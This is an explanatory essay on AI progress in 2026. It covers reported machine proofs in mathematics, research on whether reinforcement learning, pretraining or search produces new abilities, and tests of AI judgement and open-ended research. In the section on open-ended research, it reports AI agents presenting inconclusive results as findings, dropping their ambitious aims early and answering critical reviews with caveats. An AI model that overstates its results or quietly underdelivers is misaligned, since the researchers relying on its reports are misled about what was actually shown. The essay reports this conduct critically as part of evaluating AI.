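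OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt, so no expert steered the model towards the answer. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't easily check this.

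The cost per result leaves out failed attempts. If each of the other 3,600 or so attempts cost as much as a successful one, each published result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. Even the higher figure is less than most universities pay a mathematician for two months.

*‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) reports that the withdrawn papers all contained the same kind of error, a wrong sign. Errors are also common in new mathematics by people, and Leech and colleagues call the number of repairs normal. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by 20 November nobody had needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean proof, although several without one had been retracted. With a Lean proof, people still need to check only that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

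The 9% success rate matters little to the claim that a model can solve these problems. A correct proof can't be a lucky guess, so 372 successes in 4,000 attempts are as strong evidence of this as 372 in 372 would be. Publishing only the successes does little harm here, though it would ruin a drug trial. But the rate matters a great deal to the claim that a model is better than people at mathematics in general. The model found nothing worth publishing on about 3,600 problems in the time it had, and a person may solve some of those first.

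### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the October results was a partial answer to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. Roughly one number in ln(x) is prime near a large number x, so one can predict how many primes there are up to x. The hypothesis, in its simplest form, is that this prediction is never wrong by much more than √x.

Bernhard Riemann connected the size of the error to the places where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the strip except a sliver that narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8, and by symmetry none to the left of 1/8. The error in the count of primes is therefore at most about x^(7/8).

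For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes up to 10⁴⁰. The October result limits the error in the prediction to around 10³⁵, or about a tenth of a percent, leaving aside smaller factors. The full hypothesis limits it to around 10²⁰.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof, which he had worked on with Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis. They used several separate checking programs, so an error would have to get past all of them. They also confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.

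Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had correctly reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. (These are seven problems with a prize of $1 million each, and the Riemann hypothesis is one.)

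This proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the October results are, because an expert guided Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account, which gives a rough idea of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the real setting that resembled it. From there, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

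One step shows the kind of thing Claude added. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for "function fields", where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, which goes back to Sergei Stepanov, works by counting repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. If one can construct such a polynomial so that every point of interest is a root at least ten times over, there can be at most 100 of those points, and more repeats would lower that limit further.

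A polynomial's root is repeated when the derivative is also zero there, as with the root 1 of (x − 1)². Whole numbers have no derivative, so for decades nobody could carry the argument over to ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude imitated repetition with "theta lifts", an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift supplies a little of the missing repetition, so they chained lifts together. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, a step Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

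Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The question, a simpler relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the two proofs establish different bounds, so one is not simply a copy of the other. At least two companies can therefore produce results of this kind, which makes it unlikely that the results depend on a peculiarity of one model's training.

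### New ideas, or old ones recombined?

A common reply is that the models only recombine what people already know, as DeepMind's hypothesis of an abstraction barrier would predict.

The description largely fits the partial Riemann result. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues also found little that was original in the ideas it combines. The paper containing the proof does prove a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together.

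The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe this way. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read it on the evening of its release. In a message that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing out a possible answer at great length, so that a few random spot checks expose a false one. The new code is neither the long code nor the short code, which earlier attempts had used. Moshkovitz suspected, however, that a proof using a more natural, known code might also exist. If so, the new code was not necessary for the result.

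Deciding whether a proof is "only" recombination requires a test that some proofs could pass and others fail. Checking whether a proof is built from known parts is not enough, because every proof in Lean consists of permitted steps from axioms and earlier definitions. By that standard all mathematics is recombination, including all human work. Calling a proof "only" recombination also understates how much work the combining takes. If a field has 1,000 known techniques and a proof applies ten of them in the right order, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument, for example, had been available to specialists for decades.

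A better test would look at whether the ideas in a proof help with later work, which would distinguish them from a trick that is useful only once. When nineteenth-century mathematicians defined a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, the definition shortened proofs all over mathematics and led people to ask questions they could not have asked before. With formal proofs, researchers could in principle measure this by taking a definition that first appears in an AI proof, using it to rewrite the proofs of other theorems, and counting the lines saved. The 2026 proofs are too recent for a fair result. Aaronson thinks people will be able to do all sorts of things with the new ideas in the October papers once they understand them, but it may take years to find out.

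Most human mathematics would fail such a test. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, his central step was to prove a link between two known kinds of object, elliptic curves and modular forms. Others had conjectured the link, and Ken Ribet had already shown that it would imply the theorem. Nobody dismisses Wiles's proof as recombination. Terence Tao explained in a March 2026 interview that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. By that standard, a new connection is enough. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that one October proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

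The objection still has some force. A few mathematicians, such as Évariste Galois and Alexander Grothendieck, are famous mainly for concepts that others went on to use. An AI system that could prove anything people asked it to, but never produced a concept like theirs, would fall short of them in that respect.

The abstraction barrier, if it exists, did not keep AI near human level at solving mathematical problems. Many mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach without new concepts. If they were right, the AI's proof contains new concepts, and the barrier does not exist, at least in mathematics. If they were wrong, the barrier may exist, but a system limited by it can still prove the most famous conjecture in the field.

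There is one recent sign that the barrier has been crossed. In early December, Alpöge announced proofs of a long list of major problems in number theory, and wrote that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition". In *The Singularity*, Woit (2026) quotes the announcement but could not find the definition in it. If Claude found the definition and other mathematicians build on it, this would be much stronger evidence of concept formation than anything in the October papers. Nobody else can judge either point until Alpöge publishes the definition.

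### The discoveries still missing

In 2023, Cunningham could not think of a clear-cut question that a language model had answered and no human could. There are now hundreds, and on those questions AI has reached the highest of Cunningham's four grades, doing better than the best human. This result does not depend on a choice of benchmark or on a conversion into hours. It also can't be due to memorisation, because the questions had no known answers.

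That rules out the rival view in the table above, that language models hardly ever add to human knowledge. But it doesn't justify raising belief in the broad claim to 81%, because that figure leaves out the view that models become superhuman only where software can check the answers. The discoveries were about equally likely under that view and the broad claim, so they barely change the odds between the two, as in the earlier example of AI outperforming the best mathematicians.

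Supporters and doubters draw much the same line between tasks with definite tests and other tasks. Yudkowsky, who called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious warning sign of dangerous AI, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams thinks it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs also don't support the narrow claim, since pretraining was only one of the methods used to build these systems.

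None of the successes tested whether AI can choose a good question. People had already stated all of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis and the setting in which to attack it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what mathematics should become instead of asking what will happen to it. This is an argument for people keeping the choice, but it gives no reason to think that AI would choose badly. An experiment could test that by having a model propose conjectures, mixing them with conjectures by leading mathematicians, and seeing which ones specialists choose to work on without knowing who wrote them.

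Patel's argument still applies outside mathematics and computer science. AI has not produced a discovery in medicine or history that compares with the Riemann proof. In medicine, this absence is weak evidence so far because clinical trials take years. It is stronger evidence in fields where new ideas need no laboratory work and experts can judge them by reading, such as parts of theoretical physics, economics and history.

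In those fields, the argument from absence is stronger now than it was in 2023. At that time, a lack of discoveries was easy to explain because the models were still too weak to make any. That explanation doesn't apply to models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the chance that AI makes a major discovery in one of these fields by the end of 2028 is 80% under the broad claim and 30% under the checkable-fields view, and that a reader considers the two views equally likely. A discovery would raise the reader's belief in the broad claim from 50% to 73%. If none appears by then, that belief should fall to 22%, which is a larger change.

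## Human text, reinforcement learning or search: which produced the ability?

The systems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026 combined pretraining with reinforcement learning and hours of computing on a single problem. Their success supports the broad claim, which covers all three methods, but it supports the narrow claim only if pretraining on human text produced the ability and the other two methods just made it easier to use.

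The answer also affects what to expect from models in other fields. If pretraining produced the ability to prove hard theorems, models may have comparable abilities in law and history, because pretraining covers those fields too. There is less reason to expect this if the ability came from the reward given by a proof checker, since those fields have no equivalent checker.

### What an automatic checker adds

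Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model writes something new, such as an attempted proof, and a program checks it. The rules of logic determine whether the proof is valid, but nobody had worked that out before, so the model learns something humans hadn't recorded.

A common method, called GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each problem and compares them. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and each correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

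If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems that most require new ideas. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at all in eight. The checker can therefore reward a good idea only after the model has produced it by chance.

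Better scores after such training don't prove that the model learned anything from the checker. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models can improve even when the rewards are spurious. In those cases, the information behind the improvement can't have come from the rewards, so training must have brought out something the model had already learned.

### Go with and without human games

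The cleanest comparison of learning with and without human examples comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict moves in games between people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began by playing at random. Before each move, a search explored likely continuations, and a neural network learned to predict the search's choices and the game's winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

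The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better and at first played better too, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. Human games were therefore not necessary for superhuman play, and predicting human moves more accurately did not mean playing better.

Search also mattered a great deal. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when the network chose its moves without looking ahead. A player that far behind would be expected to win about 1 game in 200,000. This comparison understates how much search contributed, because the network had learned from moves that search had found.

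### Many attempts at the same problem

For language models, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this by allowing a model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has made n attempts and c of them were correct, the estimate, as given by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, is:

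pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and in 56 of them all three are wrong, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the original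 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and could not go beyond it. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. But R1 had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so the contrast doesn't show where the new abilities first came from.

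An example shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose 80% of a set of problems can be solved only with algebra, and the other 20% only by drawing a diagram. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training makes it use algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 74%. But with ten attempts per problem, the original model solves 99.9% of the problems and the trained model solves 93%, because the trained model rarely draws a diagram.

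Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if each method is the only way to solve some problems, any shift between methods that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. The theorem doesn't establish this for real models, because it assumes a fixed list of methods, and training might add one.

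### When success is luck

Allowing many attempts can also reward guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the model got every question right at least once. Random guessing among 30 answers would have a 98.7% chance of getting a question right at least once in 128 attempts.

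The problem affects well-known tests too. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Wu and colleagues report that one model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after it. A program guessing at random would be expected to solve 99.97% in the same number of attempts. The original model's lead with that many attempts is therefore almost no evidence that it reasons better.

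Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 1.1% of the problems in at least 80% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that figure to 12%. The training therefore made the model more reliable, but this measure doesn't show whether the model could already solve the same problems occasionally.

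Luck doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of 25, they found at least one valid solution. Their results for up to a few hundred attempts are reasonably good evidence that base models already contain many of the solutions.

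### Evidence that training can add something

The best-known opposing result is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original model failed no matter how many attempts they allowed.

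Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, later tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On a hard graph-colouring task, training had raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Across 3,404 questions of many kinds, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original did solve. Some of those 175 may have been lucky guesses. On three puzzle types, ProRL's first version stayed ahead of the original model even at the largest number of attempts tested.

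The original model in this comparison had already learned from R1's solutions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. Because some of its starting ability came from R1's reinforcement learning, the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by controlling all the training data. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. An answer counted only if every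 step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a different kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to these stories when they made up 0.1% or less of the data, but at 1% the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations. The base model therefore needed some familiarity with the new kind of story, though not with problems as hard as those it later learned to solve.

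Other results depend on how developers set up the training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model that solves a problem one time in eight is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their method penalises wrong answers directly, so eight failures still push the model to try something else.

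Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher before reinforcement learning, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied some of the missing ideas, so this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can find them by itself. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to use a search tool on questions that require one fact to look up another. After training, the model solved 81 of 100 questions within 64 attempts, up from 77. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance.

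In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught a small Qwen model to solve problems in an invented number system by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%. The model taught both exceeded 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. The researchers saw no new method emerge. This supports the view that reinforcement learning depends on earlier training, although the short training run and small model left little opportunity for a new method to emerge.

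### Why reliability can become a new ability

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both sides of the dispute by giving two Qwen3 models 120 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Attempts allowed | 4B model, before | 4B model, after | 8B model, before | 8B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
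| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The trained models' lead is gone by 256 attempts. The researchers then let the smaller base model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. With replacements throughout, the base model solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did. Much of the gain from training therefore came from a small number of better token choices, and the loss of variety was partly avoidable.

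Small improvements of this kind can make a long task possible, because one wrong step can ruin it, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Training that only makes single steps more reliable may therefore let a model complete a proof that was practically impossible before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that, by improving simple steps, reinforcement learning builds complex reasoning absent from the base model.

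Saying that a base model "already contains" a solution is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The narrow claim depends on whether the base model would find the proof in a practical number of attempts. The pass@k studies show that base models can often do this for competition problems, but the studies tested small models on questions people had already answered.

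### Search around a fixed model

A system can also discover something without changing the language model. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2023, did this for the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible, without any three forming a line, from a grid that has three positions in each dimension and edges that wrap around. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest set known before FunSearch had 496.

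FunSearch looked for a short program that gives each point a priority. A fixed procedure then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The search repeats four steps:

1. It shows the language model some of the best programs so far.
2. The model writes a new one that combines or changes them.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the resulting set.
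4. If the program is valid, it goes into a database, and high-scoring programs are more likely to appear in later prompts.

The model wrote around a million programs, and the best one produced a set of 512 points. The model's parameters didn't change throughout, so the new information came from the evaluator's scores.

Keeping good intermediate results makes such a search far more efficient than repeated guessing. Suppose reaching a record takes 20 successive improvements, and each proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the next one. A search that keeps every improvement needs about 200,000 proposals on average. If the improvements are independent, guessing all 20 in a single proposal would take about 10⁸⁰ proposals on average. Pass@k, which counts separate attempts, can therefore greatly underestimate what a model can achieve as part of a search.

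AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's 2025 successor, edits whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needs 49. Genewein and colleagues also mention its improvements to circuits in production chips. Results got worse when AlphaEvolve's developers gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its best earlier programs, and also when they used only a small language model. Search and the model's own ability therefore both contributed. But the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve had further training after pretraining, so these tests don't isolate the effect of human text.

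### Learning from experience

David Silver and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will soon learn more from their own actions than from human data. Human text can't contain discoveries nobody has made, but a system that acts and observes the results can keep producing new data as it improves. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

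The usual reply is that such learning works only because pretraining came first. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning refines how models reason over what they know but does not teach them about the world from scratch. AlphaGo Zero could start without pretraining and learn from its first game, because even a random game of Go has a winner. A language model that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular 20-token answer with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so a checker would reject everything it wrote and the model would have no successes to learn from.

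This reply is convincing about how learning starts, but it doesn't show that human text limits how far learning can go. AlphaProof needed the first 100,000 proofs, but most of its practice came from proofs no person had written. Silver's new company is trying to do without human data. If it succeeded outside games, the reply would be wrong about the start too, but that success would be evidence for a different method, not for scaling language models.

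### Separating the contributions

To find out which method produced an ability, researchers would have to remove or vary one method at a time and keep the rest the same. Even then, the methods' contributions may not be separable. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems with pretraining alone, none with reinforcement learning alone, and 60% with both. Reinforcement learning adds 55 percentage points after pretraining and nothing without it, so no single percentage describes its share.

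A more useful experiment would measure how much each input helps as it grows. Researchers would pretrain several models on different amounts of text, vary the amount of reinforcement learning each one receives, and test every combination with and without search. Some models would receive random rewards, to show how much of the improvement depends on rewarding correct answers. If performance on new problems rose mainly with pretraining, that would support the narrow claim. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's study does part of this with small models, but each additional pretraining run would be very expensive at the scale of the leading models.

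The pretraining text would also have to be written by humans. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 (2024) describes using earlier Qwen models to write mathematics and programming material for pretraining. Some abilities of Qwen's base models that seem to come from human text may therefore come from the further training of those earlier models. This weakens every comparison that assumes such a base model learned only from human text.

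Companies disclose little about how they divide their compute, and the figures they have released vary widely. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, the model underlying R1, and about 147,000 for turning it into R1, or roughly 5% as much. For V3.2, in December 2025, it reported using more than 10% as much compute after pretraining as during it. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart with about equal amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These figures don't measure how much each stage contributed to ability, because a small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour greatly and a large run may use most of its compute on failed attempts.

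OpenAI could run a much cheaper test, with no training, by giving the base model behind its October results the same 4,000 or so problems, allowing thousands of attempts at each, and checking every proof in Lean to rule out lucky answers. If the base model solved a substantial share of the 372 problems, pretraining would account for much of the ability. A failure would be harder to interpret, because base models often ignore instructions and might never write a complete formal proof even if their attempts contained the right idea.

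## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to judgement?

A program can usually check within minutes whether a model's proof is valid or its software works. Most work can't be checked this way. A company that reorganises a department may wait years for the results, and never finds out how a different plan would have turned out. A system that is better than people at mathematics and programming is therefore not necessarily better at strategy, teaching or choosing what to research.

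People can judge answers that can't be checked automatically, but they are slow. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts took 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate one short criticism of a philosophical argument. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person 83 years of full-time work.

People who expect scaling to lead to broadly superhuman AI think that skills learned on checkable problems will carry over to judgement. To solve a hard mathematical problem, a model has to notice its own errors and abandon approaches that aren't working, which lawyers and historians also have to do. Others expect reinforcement learning to improve mainly the skills it rewards. Both groups expect today's models to be better at mathematics than at judgement, so that gap doesn't support either view, but they disagree about whether it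 will close.

Models' abilities can be uneven even across tasks with definite results. In January 2026 METR noted that models' time horizons were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when the model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR partly attributed this to poor perception, so a skill can lag for reasons other than the lack of a checker.

### Rating philosophical arguments

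Cooper and colleagues built a test of judgement on questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They reason that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular argument against it is good. The dataset contains 951 criticisms of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts scored each criticism from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether it is correct and how central the point it criticizes is to the text, and then gave it an overall score.

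One text gives an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this criticism overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another criticism is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", because it implies that people should do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 mistakenly gave the first criticism 0.9 for strength.

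Models rate the same criticisms, and one measure of their error uses pairs of criticisms of the same text. If a model ranks a pair in the opposite order from the human rater, its error for that pair is the difference between the two human scores. For example, the error is 0.1 if the model reverses criticisms that the person scored 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.8 if it reverses criticisms scored 0.9 and 0.1.

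In their 2025 experiments, Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length usually didn't help. This is mild evidence against transfer, because developers train that kind of reasoning largely on mathematics and code. The models in those experiments are now well out of date, but METR (2026) has since used the dataset to test newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5. According to Newsroom America, models that scored philosophical arguments for METR's November 2026 update still fell short of human performance.

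The test could detect a model somewhat better than a single expert, though matching the experts would not by itself show superhuman judgement. Suppose two equally good raters make independent errors and their scores correlate at 0.64. A perfect judge's scores would then correlate with each rater's at 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A model that agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other might therefore be a better judge than either.

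It might also have learned one person's preferences, since Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 criticisms and nobody else rated more than 211. It could also guess some of the answers from style, because the long criticisms that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, while the long ones written by models are more often weak.

### Designing tests and inventing methods

For the same update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR had models design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 produced work that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

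The two descriptions are compatible if a design can be acceptable without being worth using. The first describes what the models can contribute now, and the second is evidence of progress. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas, so the share of the models' designs that are useful should be compared with the share for people working under the same conditions.

Inventing a training method would be a different kind of test, because a computer can measure how much the method helps. Researchers could ask a model to match a recent human method that it had not seen. But if a newer model had already read about the method, a higher score wouldn't show that it was more inventive.

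A failure on such a test would count somewhat against the view that models become superhuman wherever software can mark the result, since the model would have feedback. But each experiment takes far more time and money than checking a line of a proof, so the model has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. Some problems are therefore less checkable than others, and a model may need good judgement about which experiments to run even when every experiment gives a numerical result.

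### Research questions with no answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a fixed measure of success. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so they could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

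The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the original authors took, then tested their ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and presented inconclusive results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with hours left and more than half of the model credit unspent.

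The agents also got reviews from other AI systems, as Kirgis and colleagues had told them to. In dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, where a good researcher would have redesigned the study.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but their preferences can't explain every fault, since both papers broke the conference's length limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, nearly all the same failures appeared. METR saw a similar contrast in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success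 and prioritized the wrong information.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the experiment had no human group working under the same limits. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so the results are good evidence that these agents could not replace months of expert work. They don't show how the agents compare with experts given six days.

Anonymous peer review would remove the graders' bias but add a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI papers also take little effort to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will be accepted. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes papers automatically, submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop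 in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

The mathematical results of 2026 answered questions that people had chosen. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without human input on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. This suggests the same shortcoming in judgement, but the evidence is weak because nobody had checked the AI reviewers against human decisions.

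### Faster research at Anthropic

AI could greatly speed up research without good judgement, as long as people supply it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

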